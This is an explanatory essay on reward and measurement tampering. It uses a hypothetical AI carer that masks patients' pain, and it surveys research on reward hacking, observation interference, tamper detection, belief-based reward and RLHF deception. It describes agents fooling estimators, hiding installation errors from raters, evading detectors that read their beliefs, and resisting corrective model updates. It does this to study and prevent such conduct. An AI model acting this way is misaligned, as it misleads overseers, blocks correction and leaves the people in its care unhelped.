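### What counts as tampering

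A carer could also lower the estimate by altering the sensor. It might turn the camera to the wall, smear the lens or replay yesterday's video. Everitt and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that stops driving because it finds a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to be at its destination.

Or it could leave the camera alone and alter the person's expression. The relaxant does this, and so does discouraging complaints.

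The agent could also exploit inputs that the estimator misreads, without altering any channel. Suppose the estimator learned from patients with sharp pain and mistakes the stillness of someone with a deep ache for rest. An agent caring for a patient could then settle on a posture that spares the wound but makes the back ache for hours. The patient would show the ache as usual and the camera would record it accurately, but the estimator would interpret it as rest. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) describes a real agent that did something comparable in a boat-racing game. It circled in a lagoon, repeatedly hitting the same targets, and scored about 20% more points than a winning strategy while losing every race.

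Everitt and colleagues formally define an agent as tampering when it changes the relation between the task-relevant features and the observation beyond that relation's intended range of variation. They loosely describe the relation by what would happen to the observation if someone intervened on the feature shortly beforehand. We can therefore test for tampering by asking whether the picture would change in the usual way if the pain suddenly stopped. It would not if the lens were smeared or the face slack, so altering the sensor and altering the expression both count as tampering. The picture would change as usual in the case of the misread ache, so the carer is gaming a bad reward function without tampering. Protection against tampering does not prevent this sort of gaming.

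It is hard to draw the line between tampering and ordinary changes in what a camera sees. Someone who holds a photograph in front of a camera has not changed how it works, because it still records whatever is in front of it. This fits the definition of tampering only because the definition refers to task-relevant features, so the designers must already have specified what those features are. They must also have specified how much variation they intended, since nobody would call it tampering when a nurse turns a patient over to wash them and hides the face for ten minutes.

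Some actions also change both a person's state and the signals the estimator receives about it. Heavy sedation may remove pain, in which case the patient's calm face accurately reflects how they feel, or it may leave some pain and remove the ability to show it. Reassurance makes frightened patients complain less, partly because they are less frightened.

*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) defines interference without relying on an intended range. In its setting, an AI assistant and a human share a goal but have different observations. An action interferes with observation if some other action would have had the same effect on the state and the immediate reward while giving the human a more informative signal. One signal is more informative than another if the second could be generated from the first without knowing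 the state. Injecting the relaxant is interference because an injection of salt water would have had the same effect on the pain and left the face readable. Sedation that relieves some pain and hides the rest may not be interference, because there may be no alternative with the same effect on the patient.

This definition also misses changes that mislead a fixed estimator without reducing the information in the signal. If a carer could train patients to smile when it hurts and grimace when it doesn't, their expressions would carry just as much information as before, and anyone who knew about the training could decode them. A fixed estimator would still treat smiles as signs of comfort and grimaces as signs of pain, so it would get nearly every patient wrong.

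Emmons and colleagues prove that even an assistant with exactly the human's goals must sometimes interfere, for instance to pass on something that only it knows, or to spare a person information that would lead them to choose worse. They also prove that a human who knows the assistant's policy can keep calibrated beliefs despite interference, though less certain ones. In the ward example, an observer who knew that the carer masks everyone would put the probability of pain behind a calm face at 0.6, so masking would gain nothing. The external estimator instead does what they call observing naively, which means it interprets what it sees as if no one had interfered.

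### Adding sensors

An obvious response is to add a second sensor, such as a microphone that picks up groans. If groans are as informative as grimaces and independent of them given the patient's true condition, an estimator that combines the two reports 0.99 when both signs are present, 0.60 when one is, and 0.02 when neither is. Treatment now gives an expected estimate of 0.29, while masking the face alone gives 0.36 because more than half of the masked patients still groan. This reverses the ranking, so the carer treats. The reversal lasts until the carer finds something that suppresses both signs, such as sedation, which lowers the estimate to 0.02.

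A second sensor can also help reveal tampering. Without interference, 9% of patients groan while showing a calm face. If the carer masks faces and nothing else, this rises to 58%, and a hospital that kept count would soon notice. In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) hope to use traces of this kind, since tampering attempts that partly fail may leave sensors disagreeing. They say that a completely successful attempt leaves no trace.

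"Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering" introduces four text datasets to test whether a detector can learn from tampering that fools only some of the checks. In one dataset, short programs move a diamond in and out of a vault, and three checks test the contents' shine, hardness and name. In some programs the diamond is gone but all three checks pass, because a hard rock has replaced it and other lines of code have rewritten the remaining checks. Detectors had to distinguish these cases from genuine passes without ever being given the true answer for a tampered case. One method trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a network's internal activations, to recognise cases where the checks disagreed, then applied it to cases where they all agreed. It beat simple baselines on three of the datasets. On the fourth, where the checks were software test cases, no method beat the baselines.

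The detectors had mixed results under mild conditions. The datasets were fixed, and nobody trained an agent to evade the detectors. Training against such a detector would reward a carer for tampering that leaves no disagreement between signals. Roger and colleagues add that traces of tampering do not show who did it. A patient who hides pain from visiting relatives would produce the same mismatch between face and voice as a carer's tampering.

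Without assumptions about what can go wrong, no number of sensors is enough. The 2017 paper by Everitt and colleagues proves this with a symmetry argument. Given any true reward function with values between 0 and 1, and any way of distorting it, we can replace every true reward $r$ with $1-r$ and adjust the distortion so that the agent receives exactly the same readings. In the same way, a ward of comfortable patients and a ward of patients whose suffering is masked can produce identical data on any number of instruments. Because the agent can't distinguish the two worlds, whatever it does well in one it does badly in the other. If the designers rule nothing out, every policy's worst-case shortfall is therefore at least half that of the worst policy.

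The same paper has a positive result, which assumes that the agent receives reports on how good a situation is from several vantage points, at most $q$ of which are corrupt. The agent can learn the truth if one vantage point is known to be safe, or if more than $2q$ of them report, because then the majority must be right. For example, three cameras are enough if at most one can fail.

This assumption is doubtful at a bedside. The proof requires every uncorrupted report to be true, but a camera that nobody has tampered with still reports calm when it is pointed at a stoical patient. The number $q$ must also cover all the reports that can fail together, so ten cameras pointed at the same slack face count as ten corrupt reports. It helps to use different kinds of evidence, such as a blood test, a nurse who asks the patient in private, and an evaluation on a day when the carer is switched off.

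Some researchers have argued informally that an agent escapes the problem if it treats its readings only as evidence about a hidden reward, since it then has no incentive to corrupt them. The 2017 paper responds with the example of an agent that learns a person's preferences by watching what they do. In one of two states, the agent always sees the person choose the action that favours staying there. The person may like that state, or the agent's sensors may misread the action there, and both explanations predict the same observations. An agent that considers misreadings rare will conclude that the person likes the state and stay for good, which is the worst possible outcome if the sensors are wrong. This example is more contrived than those that fool an ordinary reinforcement learner, and the paper allows that such agents may be less vulnerable.

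In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) discuss adding sensors to a vault where an AI guards a diamond. They think it sensible to install many independent sensors, and even cameras that watch each other. But they object to relying on this arrangement because it may break down once an AI can carry out sufficiently sophisticated plans. If it does hold, they consider that an empirical accident, and they want methods that work in the worst case. They also think it dangerous and unstable to need ever more sensors to protect the diamond from the AI that guards it. They regard a human inspector as one more sensor, since a capable enough AI could incapacitate the inspector and write the report itself.

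Each new instrument changes which trick is easiest, but the agent still has a reason to look for one. This instability is harder to dismiss than the lack of a worst-case guarantee, which someone running a carer on a single ward can accept because most engineering depends on things that merely happen to hold. Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* locates the danger in cases where tampering is easier than achieving the goal. Pain that no drug relieves well is such a case, because a relaxant fools the estimator the first time. Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* considers having an AI help design the extra sensors or experiments, and offers counterexamples to that too.

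### Rewarding the whole history

The other reply is to let the reward depend on what the agent did as well as on what the sensors recorded:

$$R_t = R(O_1, A_1, \dots, O_t, A_t)$$

Everitt and colleagues show that some reward function of this form avoids input tampering whenever a deterministic policy exists that reliably performs the task. This works because the history shows whether the agent has followed that policy so far, so the function can give reward only while it has. In the gridworld, such a function would reward an agent that takes one step up, steps to the right and stops.

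They acknowledge that a designer who could write down that reward function could more easily program the policy directly. A hospital could reward its carer for following a fixed dosing protocol, and the carer would then have no reason to touch anyone's face. But it would never find a better treatment, and somebody would still have to show by other means that the protocol relieves pain.

Giving the external estimator the carer's action log is more useful, but how much it helps depends on which actions the estimator accounts for. Suppose it accounts for treatment lowering the probability of pain to 0.2, but not for the effect of the relaxant. The expected estimate is then 0.20 for treating, 0.14 for masking and 0.03 for doing both, so the carer does both. This is better for patients than masking alone, but one treated patient in five is still in pain, and nobody will notice that the treatment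 failed because the relaxant hides the patient's expression. If the estimator also accounts for the relaxant, masking no longer lowers the estimate. The carer then chooses treatment, which gives 0.20, over masking, which gives 0.60.

A carer that explores will find tricks that the estimator's model leaves out. Hibbard, and later Everitt and colleagues, considered computing the reward from the agent's own beliefs instead.

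## Rewarding the agent's own belief about the person

In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Bill Hibbard responded to the delusion box by proposing that AI agents should evaluate the world using a model built from earlier observations, as he does with his dogs. He cannot see them, but he is confident that they are in the kitchen, and because he cannot hear them he believes they are resting. From this mental model, he judges that they are reasonably happy. Their happiness matters to him, and he has no wish to do anything that would make the model wrong. When a film on television shows him things that are not happening, he recognises them as make-believe and does not change his beliefs about the dogs.

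### Utility computed from a learned model

Hibbard's agent works in two steps. From its history $h$ of actions and observations, it first infers the model of the world that best explains that history:

$$q = \arg\max_{q'} P(h \mid q')\,\rho(q')$$

Here $\rho$ is a prior probability that favours short programs. The agent then computes its utility, which takes the place of a reward from outside, by averaging over the model's internal states $z$:

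$$u(h) = \sum_z P(z \mid h, q)\, u_q(h, z)$$

For the AI carer, $z$ would include whether the patient is in pain. If $u_q$ is $-1$ when there is pain and 0 when there is none, then $u(h)$ is minus the probability the carer assigns to the patient being in pain. The history has to include actions, because an agent whose utility ignored them could not take into account that one of its own actions had blocked its view.

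The designers have to write the utility function before the agent has learned any model. Hibbard proposes that they write a specification, such as "1 when John Smith is healthy, and 0 otherwise", which the agent later matches to some structure in its learned model. This makes the large assumption that algorithms for the matching are available. If nothing matches, the agent fails or keeps learning.

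Hibbard tests the idea on a toy world with three hidden yes-or-no variables. They step through a fixed cycle, except that one of them has a 1% chance of flipping at each step. The agent observes two of the variables and scores a point whenever its action matches the third. It also has a delusion box, which lets it overwrite its observations. Hibbard proves that the agent will not use the box. While it watches the two variables, it can work out the third, but if it stopped watching, the occasional flips would make its guesses less accurate over time. In a deterministic world, an agent that had learned the cycle would have no incentive to keep watching. Hibbard says he has shown that agents avoid self-delusion in examples, but has not proved it for any broad class of agents.

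His example is favourable because the agent scores for knowing the hidden variable, whatever its value. An agent caring for a person should score when that variable has a good value, and it is less obvious that such an agent has any reason to find out what the value is.

### Plans judged by the current model

Everitt and colleagues generalize the proposal. An agent that plans needs a model to predict what it will observe, and such a model usually keeps a belief state $B_t$. This is a summary of past observations and actions that is detailed enough that the full record would not improve the model's forecasts, whatever policy the agent follows. The belief state could be a list of probabilities, or the internal activity of a neural network that carries information from one step to the next. In a belief-based design, the reward is a function of the belief state, $R_t = R(B_t)$, so an observation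 affects the reward only by changing what the agent believes.

A carer that could retrain its own predictive model might make it predict that every patient is comfortable. The design avoids this by having the carer judge its plans with its current model. That model predicts that the patient will still be in pain after the retraining, so the carer gains nothing by retraining.

But an agent's model also changes for good reasons as the agent learns, and these changes can alter what the numbers in its belief state mean. In an example from Everitt and colleagues, one model represents 90% confidence in the first of two states as $(0.9, 0.1)$, and its successor represents the same confidence as $(0.1, 0.9)$. A fixed reward function based on the first number would then encourage the opposite behaviour, although nothing in the world has changed. They call this time-inconsistency, meaning that the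 agent prefers different plans at different times because its objective has shifted.

An agent that takes these shifts into account when it plans may have an instrumental goal to preserve its predictive model, so that its later self keeps pursuing the present objective. On a ward, such a carer might resist a software update that corrects a mistake about pain in elderly patients, unless the engineers also adjusted its reward function to match.

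The other kind plans as if its current model were going to choose all its future actions. It calculates that changing a future model would not affect the reward, so it has no incentive to protect or corrupt its predictive model, and the engineers can update that model freely. But because its plans ignore these updates, it could begin a course of treatment that the updated agent abandons halfway.

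Both results assume a fixed reward function and a private predictive model, meaning one that affects the world only through the agent's actions. The second assumption could easily fail in a hospital. Suppose a screen displays the carer's estimate of each patient's pain, and nurses bring morphine when the number is high. The carer's belief would then affect the patient directly, and the carer might have reason to adjust its model to produce high numbers.

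Belief-based reward prevents input tampering only if the reward function also reads the belief state correctly. If it misreads some belief states, the agent can earn reward by entering them. Everitt and colleagues are somewhat reassured that an agent with no interest in altering its model leaves a stable relation between the world and its belief states, so people can interpret those states "at least in principle".

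The observations must also carry the information. A belief state can't contain more than the history it summarises, and training a model to predict observations teaches it to track pain only if pain will affect something it might observe. The gridworld with the fake diamonds meets this condition because the agent can clear the fakes from its view and see the real diamonds again, so remembering where they are helps it predict what it will see. A muscle relaxant that wears off is similar, because a carer that has to predict the patient's face this evening needs to track the pain the drug is hiding now. But if a patient can never move or speak again, and their pain affects no sensor reading, the model could stop tracking the pain without predicting any worse.

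It also matters which variable the reward refers to. Everitt and Hutter showed in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) that rewarding states of the world doesn't guarantee safety, because an agent's own reward signal is part of the world. If the utility function refers to that signal, the best state is one in which the agent has fixed the signal at its maximum, and an agent that correctly believes it has done so gets full utility. Similarly, a carer rewarded for believing that the patient *looks* comfortable would mask the pain, and its beliefs would be entirely accurate.

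### The patient example again

Now suppose the reward is minus the probability that the carer itself assigns to the patient being in pain. As before, the patient grimaces in 90% of cases with pain and 10% of cases without. The table compares the carer's probability with the external estimator's, which is based only on the image.

| What the carer does | True probability of pain | External estimator, on average | Carer's own belief, on average |
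|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Treats | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Masks | 0.60 | 0.14 | 0.60 |
| Treats and masks | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.20 |

The last column matches the truth in every row because the carer takes its own injection into account when it sees a calm face. Since only treatment lowers the number, the carer treats the person.

Treating and masking does equally well in this table, so nothing yet gives the carer a reason to leave the face alone. A reason appears if it can act on what it sees. Suppose that a second dose would again cut the probability of pain to a third, and that giving it costs the carer 0.1 in reward. After the first dose, the carer has these options:

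- It can stop there, for a loss of 0.20.
- It can give everyone a second dose. The probability of pain falls to 0.07, and with the cost of the dose the loss is 0.17.
- It can look at the face and give a second dose only to patients who grimace. Pain then has an average probability of 0.08, about a quarter of patients need the dose, and the loss is 0.11.

A carer that has masked the face cannot use the last option, so masking costs it 0.06.

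### When the carer would rather not look

The carer in this example gains from looking because of what it does next. Looking by itself can't be expected to lower its belief. Suppose it has treated the patient and believes the probability of pain is 0.2. It expects a grimace with probability 0.26, which would raise its belief to 0.69, and a calm face with probability 0.74, which would lower it to 0.03. On average,

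$$0.26 \times 0.69 + 0.74 \times 0.03 \approx 0.20$$

This is the belief it started with, and the same holds for any observation $o$:

$$\sum_o P(o)\,P(\text{pain} \mid o) = P(\text{pain})$$

The equation follows from the rules of probability and applies to every coherent agent, meaning one whose expectations about what it will see agree with its beliefs about the patient. Such a carer can't lower its belief by choosing a flattering camera angle or an easy question, because it knows that the angle is flattering or the question is easy and gives the result less weight.

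However, this protects the patient only if the reward is linear in the belief, so that each percentage point of believed pain lowers the reward by the same amount. Suppose the developers instead give a reward of 1 for every patient the carer believes is comfortable, meaning that it puts the probability of pain at 0.5 or less. The table compares what a carer that has treated its patient can expect under this rule, under the linear reward, and under a reward for guessing correctly whether the patient is in pain, which resembles Hibbard's toy world.

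| Reward | Without looking | After looking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for a correct guess about pain | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Minus the believed probability of pain | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| 1 if the believed probability is at most 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.74 |

A carer with the threshold reward is certain to get the reward if it doesn't look. If it looks, it loses the reward whenever the patient grimaces, which happens about a quarter of the time. So it treats the patient once and then avoids checking whether the treatment worked. The option of a second dose doesn't change this. If the carer looks and treats again whenever it sees a grimace, its belief always ends up below 0.5, but the extra doses reduce its expected reward to 0.97.

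With an untreated patient, the incentive is reversed. The carer's belief of 0.6 is above the threshold, so it gets no reward unless an observation lowers that belief enough. Looking at the face would do so 42% of the time. A weaker check that detects a third of the patients in pain and never raises a false alarm would earn more reward. It clears 80% of patients, and the carer's belief for each of them falls to exactly 0.5, which is just low enough. If treatment reduces the reward by more than 0.2, the carer does better by giving everyone this weak check and treating nobody. It deceives neither itself nor anyone else, since it believes each cleared patient has a 50% chance of being in pain, and half of them are.

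The problem comes from putting a cut-off on the belief rather than on the pain. If the developers rewarded the carer's probability that the pain is below four out of ten, looking would again be neutral, because the reward would still be proportional to a probability. But a reward function computed from a neural network's belief state may have a complicated shape that nobody chose, and it isn't guaranteed to be linear.

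The reward for correct guesses gives the carer a reason to look, but it is just as high when the carer is certain the patient is in agony as when it is certain the patient is comfortable. If developers added some of this reward to the linear one, the carer would have a reason to look even when it couldn't act on what it found, but it might also value keeping patients in predictable conditions.

### Sympathy Reward and the motive to look away

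People aren't coherent agents of this kind, and they provide the only working example of something like a reward based on beliefs about other people's welfare. In *Social drives 1*, Byrnes calls it Sympathy Reward, meaning pleasure when a friend or someone we admire seems happy and displeasure when they seem to be suffering. He attributes it to groups of neurons in the hypothalamus and brainstem. He has little hope that psychological experiments could settle this hypothesis about the brain, because almost any result would be easy to explain afterwards, but most of the behaviour it is meant to explain is familiar.

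On this account, Sympathy Reward can fail to respond to someone's suffering in five ways. We may not be thinking about the person. We may be thinking about them without registering them as a person, for instance because we are looking at a deformity instead of their face. We may see them as an enemy, so their suffering feels good. We may see them as unimportant, which weakens the reaction. Or we may wrongly believe they are doing well.

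Only the last of these requires a false belief about how the person feels. In the other four cases, someone could correctly say, if asked, that the person was suffering, and still feel little or nothing. The brain's reward seems to depend on which thoughts are active and how they present the other person, whereas the carer's reward is calculated from its belief about the patient at every time step. This is an advantage of the artificial design, because the carer could not raise its reward by thinking about something else. The design would lose this advantage if the belief state, like human attention, represented a patient in detail only while the carer was dealing with that patient.

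People also have a motive to cause these failures, by looking away or by finding reasons why the sufferer deserves it or is really fine. The equation in the last section rules this out for a coherent agent, which can't expect reasoning to make its beliefs more favorable. But what people want to be true can influence their reasoning, and a trained neural network isn't guaranteed to be coherent either.

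Byrnes finds it more puzzling that people ever pay attention to a suffering friend. Part of his answer is Approval Reward, the pleasure of being liked and admired by people we like and admire. People enjoy thinking of themselves as compassionate because others would admire that. In *Reward Function Design*, he adds that merely imagining this approval gives a small, immediate reward, and guesses that people may seek it 10,000 times a day. Someone who turns away from a friend in distress therefore loses a little pride at once, whatever happens to the friend. He also mentions love, and anxiety, which makes it hard to stop thinking about something upsetting.

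Approval Reward also restrains sympathy where it goes wrong. Sympathy alone gives us some motive to slip antidepressants into an unhappy person's drink, or to put them into a machine that simulates a happy life, even if they have said they don't want it. Byrnes credits Approval Reward for the fact that we mostly don't want to do such things. If he is right, human kindness depends on two rewards that partly correct each other, and a design that copied only sympathy would lack that correction.

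A rough equivalent for the carer would be a bonus for checking on patients. In the threshold example, where the carer can give a second dose after a grimace, a bonus of 0.03 would be enough to make it look. But the bonus rewards anything that counts as a check, so a carer that would prefer not to find anything has reason to choose the most superficial one. Human approval has a similar weakness. Byrnes explains that we judge how sympathetic people are mainly by how they treat the sufferers they deal with, and that we tend to blame those who get involved without fully solving the problem more than those who were never there. This gives people a reason to stay away from those who are suffering.

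### Agents that seek information about others

Researchers in active inference have a reply to the worry about looking away. Active inference is a theory of perception and action on which agents act to make the world fit their preferences and to reduce their uncertainty about it. Since the second aim is part of the objective, Da Costa and colleagues describe their empathetic agent as naturally curious about others. It might ask people how they are and what they plan to do. In the sketch of an agent concerned only with one person's harm $H$, the agent chooses the action $a$ that minimises

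$$G = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[P(H \mid a, d)\,\|\,P(H \mid d)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[-\log P(o \mid H, d)\big]$$

where $d$ is the data so far and $o$ the coming observation. The first term, risk, measures how far the predicted distribution of harm is from the preferred one, $P(H \mid d)$. The second, ambiguity, measures how unpredictable the observation would still be to someone who knew the amount of harm.

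In the patient example, the ambiguity term favors masking the patient's face, although Da Costa and colleagues present it as a drive to get observations that reveal the hidden state. One patient in ten has the wrong expression, so the face is a little unpredictable even if we know whether the patient is in pain, and the ambiguity is 0.33 (using natural logarithms). A face slackened by the drug is completely predictable, so the ambiguity is zero if the agent's model takes the injection into account. If the preferred probability of pain is 5%, $G$ is 0.46 for treating the patient and 0.14 for treating and masking, so the agent treats and masks.

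An observation can be predictable without being informative. Information gain, the amount by which the agent expects an observation to change its beliefs, is the better measure. It is 0.25 for the treated patient's face and zero for the masked one. An objective that subtracted information gain from risk would favour leaving the face readable. Da Costa and colleagues relate $G$ to information gain, but through an inequality, so minimising $G$ isn't the same as maximising information gain. Their proposal is conceptual and they may well refine it, but the claim that such an agent will want to know how a person feels depends on this detail.

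The simulations by Albarracin and colleagues include information gain explicitly. In one version, each player in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma gets a bonus for actions that should reveal how much its partner cares about others. With this bonus, both players cooperated in 95% of rounds when they gave the partner's outcome a weight of 0.6 and in none when they gave it no weight, so the bonus did not replace concern for the partner. Albarracin and colleagues say they have not isolated what the bonus contributes.

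The simulations don't test whether curiosity would overcome a motive to look away, because the players always saw how each round ended. Another result suggests that an agent can be exploited even when its beliefs are accurate. A player that gave its partner's outcome a weight of 0.6 met a partner that always defected. It predicted the defections almost perfectly, but it went on cooperating in at least 97% of rounds and earned nothing, because nothing in its objective allowed it to withdraw its concern. Byrnes describes a milder human version, in which people who know that we care about them can influence us through the emotions they display. A patient who wants more opioids might influence an AI carer in the same way.

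*Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (Yoshida and Man, 2025) comes closer to the carer's situation. Its agents have to keep their own internal condition within healthy limits. In three simple environments, agents that could observe a partner's internal condition helped only when the partner's distress also worsened their own condition. Other agents learned to infer that distress from the partner's outward display. They worked backwards from how their own condition produced displays, assuming that the partner's body was similar to theirs. This suggests that a reward based on an inferred state can produce helping, at least in very small worlds. But the method works only if feelings and displays are linked in the usual way. If a drug changed the partner's facial expression, the agent would infer the wrong state unless it also modelled the drug.

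### Errors in the model and in the reading

Belief-based reward removes the incentive for tricks that the agent's model covers. A carer that understands what relaxants do gains no reward by using one, and the same is true of smearing a lens or replaying video. The remaining risks are in the agent's model and the function that reads its beliefs, rather than in the sensors.

Hibbard acknowledged the first problem in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014). Errors in the learned model become errors in the utility function, and even a good model is only approximate, because the agent's experience and computing power are limited. He warned that such errors can cause serious failures that are less subtle than an agent deceiving itself. Suppose the carer has wrongly learned that the relaxant relieves pain and cuts the probability of pain to 0.1. It will then prefer the relaxant to the real treatment,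 which cuts it only to 0.2. The carer isn't trying to fool anything, and the calm faces that follow will never correct its mistake. Correcting it takes other evidence, such as what patients say once the drug has worn off.

Choosing actions by their believed effect also tends to select actions whose benefits the agent has overestimated. Suppose the carer has ten drugs, all useless, and its estimate of the probability of pain after each one is 0.6 plus a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1. The drug with the lowest estimate will on average appear to reduce the probability to about 0.45. A carer with a good sense of its own uncertainty would expect a smaller benefit from that drug than the estimate suggests. One that takes its estimates at face value will keep finding promising drugs that do nothing, and the best drug will look more promising as the number of drugs increases.

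The second problem is that training can make the agent's belief state harder to read reliably, depending on which parts of the agent the reward changes. *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (Byrnes, 2026) contrasts two arrangements. If the reward adjusts the whole network, including the part that holds its beliefs, training can favour versions in which the agent still knows about the patient's pain but represents it in a form that the reward function misses. Byrnes describes the brain as keeping beliefs and desires separate. Prediction errors update the beliefs and rewards update only the desires, so the reward puts no direct pressure on the beliefs to become unreadable.

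He thinks this separation makes such designs worth studying but doubts that it would be enough. In a footnote added a few days after publication, he describes how an agent could still learn to evade a detector that reads its beliefs. If the agent happens on a plan that the detector misses, that plan earns more reward, and the agent will choose it more often. The carer could learn to evade its detector in the same way, without any change to the patient's face, the camera or the carer's ability to predict what the patient will do. Suppose the reward function responds strongly when the carer represents a patient as a person in pain, and weakly when it represents the same patient as a case with raised pulse and restricted movement. Both representations might predict the grimace equally well, but the carer would lose less reward whenever it happened to use the second, so it would gradually learn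 to think about its patients that way.

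## What happens when models are trained on estimated feelings

Nobody has given an AI carer access to drugs and rewarded it for its beliefs about pain, but developers do train chatbots on estimates of how people react to them. These estimates come from human raters, from language models that judge a conversation or play the user, or from users who press a thumbs-up button. Using only words, a chatbot can raise the estimate without doing the person any good.

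### Raters who see only part of what happened

Developers usually train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People choose between pairs of outputs, and developers fit a reward function to those choices, then train the model to increase that reward. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) analyzes what a model learns from this training when the raters see only part of what it did.

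In their analysis, a sequence of states $s$ has a true value $G(s)$, but the rater sees only the observations $O(s)$ and forms a belief $B$ about what happened. The rater tends to choose whichever output has the higher expected value under that belief. With enough comparisons, and if each sequence always produces the same observations, RLHF learns the following function, up to a constant:

$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B(s' \mid O(s))\, G(s')$$

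This is how good the sequence looks to the rater. The rater overestimates what the model achieved when this value exceeds $G(s)$ and underestimates it when the value is lower.

Lang and colleagues define two ways in which training can go wrong, both relative to a reference policy. A policy shows deceptive inflation if it increases the average overestimate and looks better to the rater as a result, as when a carer masks a patient's pain. It shows overjustification if it reduces the average underestimate but achieves less, as when a carer wakes its patients every hour for a pain score so that the record shows how comfortable they are. They prove that if the best-looking policy is not truly the best, and the truly best policy is not the best-looking, then the best-looking policy must show at least one of these failures relative to the truly best one.

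Their main example is an agent that installs graphics drivers and then CUDA, a software toolkit. The rater sees only a log. The agent can skip CUDA, try to install it normally, or try with error messages suppressed. If the log doesn't mention CUDA, the rater thinks there is a probability $p_{\text{hide}}$ that the installation failed and the agent hid the error, and otherwise assumes that the agent skipped it. To see when hiding pays, let skipping cost nothing, a visible failure cost $f$ and a hidden failure cost $f + h$. A successful installation looks the same with or without suppressed messages, so only failures matter. The rater charges $f$ for a visible failure and $p_{\text{hide}}(f+h)$ for an empty log, so hiding pays when

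$$p_{\text{hide}} < \frac{f}{f+h}$$

With $f = 5$ and $h = 1$, the threshold is 0.83. A rater who is 80% sure that an empty log conceals a failure would still teach the agent to conceal failures. Lang and colleagues ran the experiment with different penalties and degrees of suspicion, and the agent switched from hiding errors to normal logging exactly where their calculation predicted. In a companion example, a successful installation normally leaves no message, and a rater who is too suspicious of a missing message teaches the agent to produce long, unwanted logs.

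Telling the learning algorithm what the rater can't see helps, but only up to a point. In Lang and colleagues' four tests on these toy problems, ordinary RLHF never found the best policy, while a version that accounted for the rater's beliefs found it in three, one of them by luck. In the fourth, the rater's choices did not contain enough information. Because a success with suppressed messages looks like any other success to the rater, the choices reveal only the average value of the two kinds of success, and a reward function that assigns high value to suppressed messages fits them equally well. The correction also requires knowing what each rater believes. For a chatbot that gives emotional support, this would include what the rater assumes about how the person felt after the conversation.

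### A simulated user with an emotion score

*RLVER* (Wang, Ma et al., 2025) trained a language model to be more empathetic, using a simulated user in place of a human rater. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, plays the user as a character with a personality, a backstory, a goal for the conversation and a hidden intention, such as wanting advice or a patient listener.

After each reply from the chatbot, the simulator works out what the reply was trying to express, whether it serves the hidden intention and how the character would feel about it. It then moves an emotion score, which runs from 0 to 100, by up to ten points in either direction, and writes the character's next message in a matching mood. The conversation ends when the score reaches either extreme or the turns run out. The chatbot's reward is the final score $e_T$, rescaled:

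$$r = \frac{e_T}{100}$$

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on 500 scenarios. They tested it on another 100 with the Sentient Benchmark, which uses the same kind of emotion score, and on everyday chit-chat, which it had not been trained on. They compared two standard reinforcement-learning algorithms, PPO and GRPO, with and without an instruction to think before replying.

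| Model | Sentient Benchmark | Conversations ending at the top score | Conversations ending below 10 | Chit-chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 13.3 | 2% | 76% | 37.8 |
| PPO | 61.7 | 24% | 23% | 53.4 |
| PPO, thinking first | 79.2 | 42% | 9% | 62.1 |
| GRPO | 68.3 | 26% | 10% | 49.2 |
| GRPO, thinking first | 72.0 | 34% | 10% | 53.0 |

The best version came close to Gemini 2.5 Pro, a far larger model, which scored 82.4. Training did little harm elsewhere, and the model's score on a mathematics test fell only from 77.8 to 76.6. The original model mostly offered structured solutions, while the trained one gave more praise and responded more often to concerns the character had only hinted at.

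Whether this training is good for anyone depends on what the characters want. In 66 of the 500 training scenarios, the character believes they did nothing wrong and wants the chatbot to agree. In another 57, the character wants sincere praise. Other characters want help with self-reflection or a critical analysis of what happened, so the simulator doesn't always reward flattery. But each character's hidden intention largely determines in advance what will raise the score. None of the listed intentions describes someone who wants to be told they are blameless but would be better off hearing that they were at fault.

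A deeper limitation is that a simulated user's feelings can't differ from the estimate of them. With the AI carer, the patient's pain and the estimate of it were separate quantities, so the estimate could be wrong. A simulated user has no feelings apart from the score. In the notation above, $G_{\text{obs}}$ equals $G$ in every conversation, so deceptive inflation, which requires an overestimate, is impossible by definition, however manipulative the chatbot becomes.

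Simulated conversations cannot measure how much the simulator may differ from real people. By default, the same simulator model, DeepSeek-V3, also graded the finished chatbots. If the chatbots had learned a phrase in training that DeepSeek-V3 scored highly but that did not move real people, the phrase would have raised their test scores too.

Wang and colleagues also tried a more demanding simulator, in which the simulated user says less about their feelings and never reveals their hidden intention. This user responded well to 33% of a sample of supportive replies, compared with 52% for the ordinary simulator's user. The best chatbot scored 59.6 with the demanding simulator, so much of what it had learned carried over, though this simulator also used DeepSeek-V3. A chatbot trained with the demanding simulator from the start scored only 44.7, even when graded by that simulator, so a developer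 who chose a simulator by these results would choose the one whose user is easier to please.

The paper calls the scores "verifiable" because the simulator derives each one step by step and records its reasons. Wang and colleagues argue that this protects against reward hacking, in which a model earns reward without doing what its designers wanted. They also show that the chatbot did not raise its scores simply by writing longer replies, which rules out one shortcut. The recorded reasons show how the simulator arrived at a score, but a person might still react differently. Better evidence comes from earlier work, in which the emotion score correlated strongly with a standard questionnaire about relationship quality and with ratings of empathy. However, that work preceded this training, and a correlation can weaken once a model is trained to raise one of the two quantities.

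### Accurate judges that a chatbot learned to fool

*Echo-N1* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports reward hacking during the training of a companion chatbot for the company NatureSelect. One reward was for sounding human, and at first a leading language model judged whether each reply came from a person. The reward kept rising while the replies became stranger. Zhang and colleagues then showed replies that had fooled the judge to Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. These models classified between 12.5% and 32.3% of them correctly, although people easily recognised them as machine-written.

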